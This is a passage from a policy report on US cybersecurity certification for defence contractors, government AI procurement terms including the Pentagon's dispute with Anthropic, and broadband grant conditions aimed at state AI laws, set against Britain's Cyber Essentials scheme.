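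The Pentagon planned four phases, starting on 10 November of successive years. Self-assessment under the new rules began in 2025. Outside assessment at level 2 was due in 2026 and government assessment at level 3 in 2027, and by 2028 the programme would have covered all relevant contracts. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended outside assessment and all later phases, as its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. Self-assessment continues and the contract clause still applies.

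### Too few assessors, or too few suppliers ready for them

Before the pause, the Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 companies to need an outside assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). In February 2026, 896 companies held a final certificate and 36 a conditional one (Elevate Consult, *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*). By mid-August, the Cyber AB put the number of certified companies at about 2,000, or 2.5% of those expected to need an assessment. The number of certified assessors also grew, from 633 in 92 approved organisations in late 2025, according to CSIS, to more than 1,100 in over 110 organisations the following August, according to the Cyber AB.

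Critics blamed a shortage of assessors. Experts interviewed by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, said the Pentagon needed thousands of them, not about 100. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI, a company that sells compliance services, instead attributes the problem to too few suppliers being ready for an assessment. It reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026, about 8% of their capacity of 1,496.

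Both complaints can be right, depending on the date. At February's full capacity, assessors would have needed more than four years to certify the remaining 78,000 firms. Finishing by November 2028 would have taken about 2,900 certificates a month, nearly twice that capacity. There would therefore have been too few assessors if suppliers had been ready, but in early 2026 the suppliers' own lack of readiness was holding them back. A 2025 survey by CyberSheath, another compliance vendor, found that only 1% of defence contractors felt fully prepared, eight years after the clause began to require what assessors would check.

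The law firm Wiley's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting* reports that the inspector general found weaknesses in how assessment organisations obtained authorisation and recommended, among other things, better checks on assessors' credentials.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) urged the Pentagon in March to plan for outside factors that could impede the programme. Contracting officials could have granted waivers where certified suppliers were scarce, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat its purpose of verification.

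### What it costs, and who pays

The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason for the pause. It estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at level 2, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and most of the rest to preparation and staff time. The federal Small Business Administration put the total far higher, at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

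CSIS explains that the estimates differ because they include different costs. The Pentagon left out the cost of new systems, security staff and repairs to weak networks because it assumed that suppliers had already implemented the 110 controls, as their contracts had required since 2017. The audits suggest that this assumption, though fair on paper, was false for many firms. A small supplier that had never met the standard had to pay the omitted costs at the same time as those the Pentagon counted.

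The SBA's figures weaken the cost argument for dropping outside assessment. If its two groups of firms are otherwise alike, self-assessment saves about $205,000 and leaves $388,600, or 65% of the cost. Most of the cost comes from the security standard, which the pause did not change. A firm can save much more under self-assessment only by omitting required controls and reporting that it has them.

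Small suppliers have other complaints that an honest firm could share. A company on a fixed-price contract cannot bill the government for certification and has to build the expense into later bids. A newcomer may have to pay for systems and an assessment before it can compete for its first award, while an established rival already has them. Large contractors have also demanded level 2 from subcontractors that handle no sensitive information, in case they do later. CSIS suggests loans for small firms and clearer limits on which suppliers need level 2, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can help pay for compliance.

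The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the assessment organisations are small businesses themselves, and that most of them met the same controls without complaint. But a firm that assesses cybersecurity will find the controls easier to meet than a metalworking firm will. The Cyber AB also admits that much of the paperwork adds little security. CSIS argues, more fundamentally, that the damage from stolen weapons data does not depend on the size of the company that lost it.

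### During the pause

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme and asked industry for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses totalling over 10,000 pages, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that more than half favoured the pause and some reform. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, who ordered the pause, argued that a certificate records compliance on one day while attackers keep changing their methods, and pointed to the speed of attacks that use frontier AI models. She also objected that the programme covers data but not the machines on a factory floor. These are good reasons to add continuous monitoring but weaker reasons to return to self-assessment, which also describes a single day and lacks independent confirmation. Davies acknowledged that the department still had to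 decide how to prove that suppliers follow the rules.

In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In the meantime, the law blog Byte Back (2026) reports, contracting officers have been ordered to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. The department can still inspect selected suppliers itself.

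The pause is also a rough test of whether the condition was driving suppliers' conduct. If they had been working towards certification only because the Pentagon was about to require it, many should have stopped. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors, in which most respondents were still pursuing level 2 or already had it, and spending had hardly changed. But firms that answer an assessor's survey are more likely than others to care about certification. Those that carried on may also have expected the requirement to return, or may have had large customers that still insisted on it, so the survey does not show that they would have acted without the Pentagon.

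By contrast, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) summarised two other surveys in August. They found that contractors had grown more confident of their compliance while their evidence for it lagged. With outside assessment suspended, the Pentagon mostly receives contractors' own assurances that they comply.

### Britain's cheaper certificate

The United Kingdom chose a much lighter condition. Its Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access controls and defences against malware. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. For the basic certificate, which costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, the firm fills in a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it and a certification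 body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a hands-on technical test.

Certification bodies issue tens of thousands of Cyber Essentials certificates a year, far more than under CMMC, but in the government's recent surveys of cyber breaches, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed the scheme. The procurement condition covers only some contracts, so most companies are never subject to it.

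The government's 2024 impact evaluation drew heavily on surveys and interviews with certified organisations, most of which said that the controls protected them against common attacks. These answers show that users like the scheme, but organisations that paid for a certificate are not neutral judges of its worth.

The figure officials quote most often is that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without. Claims are closer to a measure of harm than anything available for SP 800-171, but the figure compares firms that chose certification with firms that did not. A manager who seeks a certificate probably also keeps backups and trains staff. The clients with secure settings in Marsh McLennan's study may have done the same.

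Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim, against 8 in every 1,000 certified ones. If the certified firms were careful enough that only 50 would have claimed without the controls, the controls would have cut claims by 84%, from 50 to 8. To explain the whole gap, careful habits would have to make firms more than 12 times less likely to claim, which seems too large an effect.

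The insurance itself could also explain part of the difference. Small British organisations can receive a modest policy free with the certificate, and some may forget they have it or decide that a claim isn't worth the trouble. Firms that buy cover separately may do so because they expect attacks. A better estimate would compare suppliers that needed the certificate for a contract with similar firms that did not, since the first group includes some that would not have sought it voluntarily.

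## Rules for AI set through government purchasing

The Pentagon can measure a supplier's cybersecurity against 110 written controls, but government buyers of AI have no agreed list of that kind. Their contracts mostly require documents, promises about data and rights to use the product. These terms affect other users of AI only if the supplier also changes what it sells to them.

### When a contract term spreads

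A supplier facing a new government requirement can change its product for all customers, build a separate government version, or decline to sell. Which choice makes commercial sense depends on what the contract would earn and what compliance would cost. For example, a hypothetical company sells software that summarises documents. A government contract would earn it $4 million before the cost of any special requirement, and maintaining a second version of the software would cost $2 million.

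| Requirement | Cost of applying it to all customers | Cost of a separate government version | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the software for errors and publish the results | $1m for the tests | $3m: $1m for the tests, $2m for the second version | Apply it to everyone |
| Keep customers' data on servers in one country | $5m | $2.4m: $0.4m for the government's data, $2m for the second version | Separate version |
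| Permit uses that some other customers object to | $9m in lost business | $5m: $3m in lost business, $2m for the second version | Decline the contract |

The testing requirement spreads to other customers because the tests cost the same however many customers see the results. The data requirement applies only to the government version because extending it to everyone would cost more than the contract earns. The company turns down the last requirement because some customers would leave even if only the government could use the software that way.

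Companies also refuse contracts for reasons other than profit. And a requirement that reaches every customer changes nothing if suppliers were already meeting it.

### Federal instructions to agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cannot regulate AI companies, but it can tell federal agencies how to use and buy AI. On 3 April 2025 it issued a memorandum on each. The memorandum on use, M-25-21, focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, offer people a way to appeal, and stop using systems that don't meet these requirements. They can waive the requirements but, as the National Law Review explains, they must publicly report each waiver and justify it.

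OMB's memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), turns some of this into contract terms. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, and they must make it reasonably easy to switch suppliers. Contracts for high-impact uses must also let the agency carry out the required tests. Many vendors had already promised business customers not to train on their data, so that term probably changed few products.

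In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, only if the models follow two principles. They must be "truth-seeking", meaning that they give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", meaning that the developer has not deliberately built in partisan judgements.

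OMB turned the order into guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December. The guidance sets no test of neutrality. Vendors supply an acceptable-use policy, a model card (a document on how the developer built and tested the model), help for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail on training and testing. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the guidance reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts, despite the order's political language. The guidance is not binding for national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there.

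Crowell & Moring warns in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that a vendor that breaks these terms risks losing the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the guidance on to its contracting staff in a letter of May 2026 with the same title. But the leading developers were already publishing use policies and model cards, so compliance takes them little extra work, and agencies may receive little that they could not have downloaded.

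### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so a clause it writes can reach a large part of the federal market. In March, GSA published the first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system for the length of the contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expressed "grave concerns" about this and other terms in a letter, *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

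GSA retreated in stages. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June redraft protected trade secrets, gave vendors notice and a chance to correct a breach before termination, and pulled back from a licence covering "any lawful Government purpose". Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source models and the wording on "unbiased AI principles". The final text largely drops that phrase and exempts fully open models from some rules on foreign control.

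*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the terms that remain in the clause. The clause applies when the government buys AI, but not when a contractor uses AI internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It must also give notice within seven days of any material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

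Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that vendors must report material violations within 72 hours. They show compliance through the terms they pass down to subcontractors, statements from those subcontractors, and records of their own checks. It is far easier for a contracting officer to confirm that these documents exist than to confirm that a company made reasonable efforts to keep its model objective. The government could use its right to test to check those efforts, but the clause does not require anyone to do so.

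| Measure | What a vendor must do | How it shows compliance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum on AI use, April 2025 | Nothing directly; agencies need its help to test high-impact systems | Agencies' tests, public inventories and published waivers | In force |
| OMB memorandum on AI buying, April 2025 | Keep agency data out of commercial training; make switching possible | Contract terms and agency monitoring | In force for new purchases |
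| "Woke AI" order, July 2025, and guidance, December 2025 | Supply a use policy, model card, user help and a reporting channel | The documents themselves, with more on request | In force; agencies add the terms to their contracts |
| GSA clause | Protect government data, make reasonable efforts at accuracy, report changes and violations | Subcontractors' statements and the vendor's records; possible government tests | In effect since 19 October 2026 as a departure from GSA's own regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow |

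### How far a buyer can push

The Department of War wanted its AI suppliers to place fewer restrictions on what it could do with their models. Its dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows what can happen when a supplier refuses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

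Anthropic had already made a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. The department had used these models since March 2025, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models.

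In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to all the department's AI services contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or obtain the models without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

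The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A company that refuses a procurement condition usually loses only the contract, but Anthropic stood to lose several times what its agreement with the department was worth.

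Hegseth argued that no vendor should hold a veto over the department. A supplier that allows only some lawful uses might object in the middle of an operation, and elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of essential AI reserves such control. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the model might not work as the government wants, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

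Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had based the limits on what its testing showed about its models. He considered the models too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, and thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's claim that the company was a security threat is also hard to reconcile with its earlier threat to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence, and with its continued negotiations after the designation.

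Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and violated the statute cited for the designation. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. That concern has some weight, because a buyer that cannot inspect a model has to rely on its supplier's good faith with each new version. But Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

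The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. It held by two votes to one that Hegseth had acted within his authority under a 2018 law on supply chain security, because assessing the risks of new technology was part of his job. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchasing during a war.

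On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case over the Pentagon label. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took the meanings of key terms from a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

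By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Until the full court takes the case, the appeals court's decision leaves the department's exclusion of Claude in place, while Lin's order strikes down the wider bans and the designation under the other law.

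Neither ruling prevents the department from buying AI elsewhere, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its vendor. The courts disagree about whether the department may also use a security law against a supplier that rejects its terms. If it may, a company that refuses a procurement condition could lose much of its business with other contractors, and the condition would work more like a binding rule. Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in a joint brief, published as TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

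Anthropic kept its two limits despite the ultimatum. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, so the department could still get its preferred terms from them. GSA sought a similarly broad licence in its March draft but gave way after public comments.

### Buyers that pool their terms

Few public buyers have the Pentagon's bargaining power, and a city that asks a large software company for its error rates may get no answer. Governments can gain influence by combining their demands. In the invented example, the company turned down a $4 million contract because even a separate version would have cost it $5 million to build. If several governments with contracts worth $6 million in total made the same demand, the company would profit from building that version, although its other customers would still not get it.

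The city of San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in late 2023 so that local governments could share their contract terms for buying AI. The coalition offers a template vendor agreement and an AI FactSheet, on which a vendor describes the system's purpose, training data, performance and known biases. By 2025 it counted more than 800 member agencies. Even if all of them were local, that would be about 2% of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns. Members do not have to use the templates, and the coalition does not appear to publish how many signed contracts contain them.

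A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contractual clauses for AI in 2023 and revised them in 2025. They are based on clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one is for other systems. The high-risk version writes many of the Act's duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, into the contract, so a city can enforce them without waiting for a regulator.

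The parties have to fill in the technical annexes, including one on how accurate the system must be, so two cities could sign identical clauses and accept very different error rates. There appears to be no EU-wide count of contracts that use the clauses. The texts of both templates are easy to find, but there is hardly any evidence on how often buyers use them, let alone whether vendors changed their products as a result.

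### Whether public buyers can check

Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese argued for using contracts to govern AI in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021). Governments buy many of their AI tools from private companies, which may refuse to explain them by claiming that the details are trade secrets. A contract can specify in advance what the vendor has to disclose and who may audit the system. An agency can also fit the terms to a particular use and revise them at the next purchase, which is much quicker than amending a statute.

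Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of procurement law at the University of Bristol, disputes this in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examines British policy. A buyer that acts as a regulator has to decide what counts as safe or fair, judge whether a product meets that standard, and keep checking after delivery. Most public bodies lack staff who can do this, so vendors tend to set the standards. Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because an agency that has promised savings from a new system has little reason to look hard for faults in it.

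The European clauses show that Ben Dor and Coglianese are right that contracts can hold strong terms. It is less clear whether agencies will use the rights they obtain, and the available evidence mostly favours Sanchez-Graells. Defence auditors found that contracting offices had not verified suppliers' compliance even with the 110 written cybersecurity controls. AI terms such as "reasonable efforts" are much vaguer, so compliance with them is probably harder to verify.

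Agencies also have trouble keeping track of the AI they have, and they cannot check the contracts for systems they don't know they run. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 agencies had submitted lists of their AI systems and plans, and that 15 of the lists had incomplete or inaccurate entries.

Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities often acquire AI outside the usual competitive process, such as through small purchases or free tools. A model contract clause has no effect on a purchase that bypasses the office that would insert it. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but the employees described ordinary purchasing rules that many other cities share.

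This evidence comes from older rules or other subjects. GSA's clause has been in effect for less than two months, and no published audit appears to have examined whether agencies enforce the AI terms in their contracts. The government's right to run its own tests partly answers Sanchez-Graells's objection, if GSA or another agency has the staff to run them. He would prefer that an independent public body set the standards and approve AI systems before agencies deploy them. Creating such a body with real powers would probably require legislation.

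## Broadband money and state AI laws

Just as procurement conditions bind companies that want to sell to the government, grant conditions can bind the states, which together with their local governments receive about a trillion dollars a year in federal grants. In December 2025 President Trump tried to use grant conditions against state AI laws, ordering that states with "onerous" ones lose access to part of a broadband programme worth about $21 billion. A year later no state appears to have lost money under the order, and the administration has not published a list of the laws it considers onerous. Fewer states have passed AI laws since the order, but it may not be the main reason.

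### Paying states to legislate

Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws (New York v. United States, 1992) or make state officers carry out federal programmes (Printz v. United States, 1997), but it can offer states money on conditions. The leading case, South Dakota v. Dole (1987), concerned a law that withheld 5% of federal highway money from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. The Supreme Court upheld the condition, even though Congress might have had no power to set a national drinking age directly. By 1988 every state had a minimum age of 21.

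Congress's power to attach conditions to federal funding has limits. Vladeck (2026), a law professor who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March, rejected the idea that because Congress may refuse to spend money, it may attach any condition it likes when it does spend. Under *Dole* and later cases, a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states in advance, relate to the purpose of the grant, not require a state to violate the Constitution, and leave the state a real choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) adds that an agency may set conditions only if Congress has given it the authority, because the power over federal spending belongs to Congress.

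### The broadband programme and the order

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 with $42.45 billion to connect places that lack fast internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. A formula sets each state's share based on its number of unconnected locations, with an adjustment for places where building is expensive. NTIA must then approve the state's spending plans. Most of the money was meant for construction, but the statute also allows "non-deployment" uses, such as mapping, training people to use the internet and providing cheap devices.

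In June 2025 NTIA dropped the programme's preference for fibre-optic cable, let satellite and wireless companies compete on price, made states choose their providers again, and withdrew its approval of non-deployment spending. The resulting plans were cheaper and left about $21 billion unspent, roughly half of the programme's funding.

Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 used that money as leverage against state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. It gives NTIA the same 90 days to issue a notice barring states with listed laws from the non-deployment money, as far as federal law permits. The order defines "onerous" only loosely. The list must include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that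 force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The department can add any other state AI law that conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

Another clause may eventually matter more because it tells every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the trillion dollars. The clause sets no deadline. A state that already has an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

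### Would the condition survive in court?

The condition easily passes two of the tests. Courts defer heavily to Congress on what serves the general welfare, and a state does not violate anyone's constitutional rights by repealing an AI law.

Whether a state has a real choice depends largely on how much it would lose (Wisconsin Legislature, 2021). In Dole, the money at stake was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), Congress had threatened to withhold all Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. The funding made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget, and the Court called the threat "a gun to the head". *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) estimates that the most exposed states could lose 2% to 3% of a year's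 spending. West Virginia could lose about $570 million, or 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget.

The Supreme Court has never drawn a clear line between the two cases, but West Virginia would lose money only once, whereas Medicaid pays for care every year. States could reply that Congress may not attach a new kind of requirement to existing funds they have come to rely on. NTIA announced the formula shares in June 2023, two and a half years before anyone attached an AI condition to them. The states' argument would be stronger if they had already been spending the money.

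Relatedness is a closer question. Highway money and the drinking age had an obvious connection, because young people were driving across state lines to drink where it was legal. The order's connection is less direct. It reasons that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so burdensome state laws that hold back those applications also weaken demand for the networks BEAD pays for, and so undermine them. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, finds this hard to take seriously, since a transparency rule for AI companies would barely affect an internet provider's ability to build. McGrail objects that the same reasoning would let NTIA withhold money from states with strict cryptocurrency laws.

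The clear-notice test is probably the hardest for the administration to meet. In Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981), the Supreme Court compared a grant to a contract, which a state can accept knowingly only if Congress states the terms unambiguously. The BEAD statute never mentions AI. A state could have foreseen the condition only if the statute allowed NTIA to impose it, so the question of notice is almost the same as the question of authority.

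The administration's best argument is that NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed use of funds is "in the public interest" and serves the purposes of the Act. The statute also lets NTIA approve any use it finds necessary for the programme's goals. McGrail answers that these phrases concern how a state plans to spend the money, not what other laws it has. He also points out that NTIA must use the allocation formula to redistribute any money a state leaves unused, and argues that this rule would have little purpose if the agency could deny a state its share over an unrelated policy.

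McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with an interest in the survival of state AI laws. But Bullock, who criticises some of those laws, also gives the states a decent chance, while cautioning that nobody knows how a court would rule. A similar case favours the states. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required grant recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. That November a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's spending clause. Such lawsuits used to be unusual, but *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, describes scores of them over conditions that the executive branch set without new legislation.

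States may struggle to get courts to consider these arguments. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. It sends disputes to a single court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that a decision outside NTIA's powers isn't a decision under the statute, but courts rarely accept that argument. A state could therefore have the better reading of the law and still wait years for its money, and Bullock thinks the prospect of delay alone might discourage some legislatures.

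### A year without a list

Congress had already considered linking broadband money to state AI laws and decided against it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators then tried to keep the ban by tying it to BEAD. Under their final drafts, only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new money would have put their existing BEAD funds at risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The December order offered no new money and put BEAD funds at risk for any state with an onerous AI law. Courts are wary of reading much into failed proposals, but the episode makes it harder to argue that Congress had approved the link all along.

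| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the executive order |
| 11 March 2026 | The 90 days end with no list of onerous laws and no notice on funding |
| 30 June 2026 | NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, tells a House subcommittee that guidance will come "this summer" |
| 3 September 2026 | NTIA opens a new round of construction grants and leaves other uses to later guidance |
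| 30 September 2026 | Senators from both parties ask for the guidance |
| 3 November 2026 | California accepts its construction money while disputing conditions unrelated to AI |
| Early December 2026 | Still no list and no notice on AI laws |

At the June hearing, Roth said that "no final decision" had been made on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress had not made broadband funding depend on whether a state regulates AI. Fortune (2026) reported the same month that the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state.

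The September round will use some of the $21 billion to reach homes and businesses that earlier rounds missed, but NTIA did not announce how much (Roll Call, 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). The day after opening the round, the agency said that further guidance would not come right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Both Republicans and Democrats have complained about the delay. Republican senators Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana signed the senators' letter described in Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

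The delay also weakens the incentive. A funding condition works by treating compliant states better than noncompliant ones, as the highway law did. NTIA has so far withheld the non-deployment money from every state, so a legislature that dropped its AI bills is no better off than one that passed them.

California's dispute is over conditions that an agency has already put in writing. Under terms the administration updated in November 2025, a state that takes BEAD money must stop enforcing rules that affect the price of broadband and net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026) urged the state to challenge the terms in court before accepting them. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion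 by 2040.

California was the last state to accept the money. It took $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people but said it would stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). It also wants to keep enforcing its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a telephone company to serve anyone in its area who asks (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The grant's terms forbid enforcing these laws, and two days later Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reported that NTIA had not changed its position. Since a grant resembles a contract, California may find it harder to object now than if it had sued first, as van Schewick advised.

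None of California's AI laws was part of this dispute, and the state has less to lose from the AI condition than the size of its grant suggests. Its formula share of BEAD was about $1.86 billion. About $440 million of that is left after construction, and the state spends more than $300 billion a year.

### Colorado's law as a target

The order names only one state law, Colorado's original AI Act of 2024. It claims that the act's duty to prevent discrimination might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. Bullock considers the act a bad law but rejects this argument because the act prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require false outputs. An earlier draft of the order also criticized California's law requiring frontier safety frameworks, but the published version does not mention that law.

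The federal threat may have helped bring about the act's replacement in May 2026, which the White House wanted, but much of the pressure came from inside Colorado. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the act since signing it, and supported a federal override of state AI laws as a way to get rid of it. The legislature had postponed the act in August 2025, months before the order.

The federal campaign continued after the act was replaced. The order had also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The deadline passed in March, and some observers assumed that the repeal had made a statement unnecessary, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The commission proposed one anyway on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month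 (States Newsroom's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

In its announcement, the FTC used Colorado's original act as its example of a state law that federal law overrides. Even the narrower replacement may be at risk under the proposal, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A policy statement cannot override a state law by itself, though companies could cite it in court. Other legislatures may conclude that narrowing a disputed law does not guarantee its protection from federal challenge, which would give them less reason to do so.

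### How an undefined threat can work

Suppose a state has $500 million in non-deployment money, and its legislature is considering a bill on AI in hiring. Nobody knows whether the Commerce Department would list such a law. If legislators see a one-in-five chance that the law would be listed and the state would lose the money, the bill has an expected cost of $100 million. A published list that left out hiring laws would cut that cost to almost nothing. A vague threat can therefore deter bills that the administration would never have acted against, as long as legislators believe it might act.

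Events in several states fit this account. During the 2026 sessions, AI bills in Louisiana, Virginia and Missouri stalled or were withdrawn by their sponsors. New Mexico's broadband office offered to review AI bills, which makes sense only if officials thought a bill could endanger the state's grant. Louisiana had particular reason to take the risk seriously, because it was one of three states whose final plans NTIA had approved and then cancelled in the 2025 restructuring.

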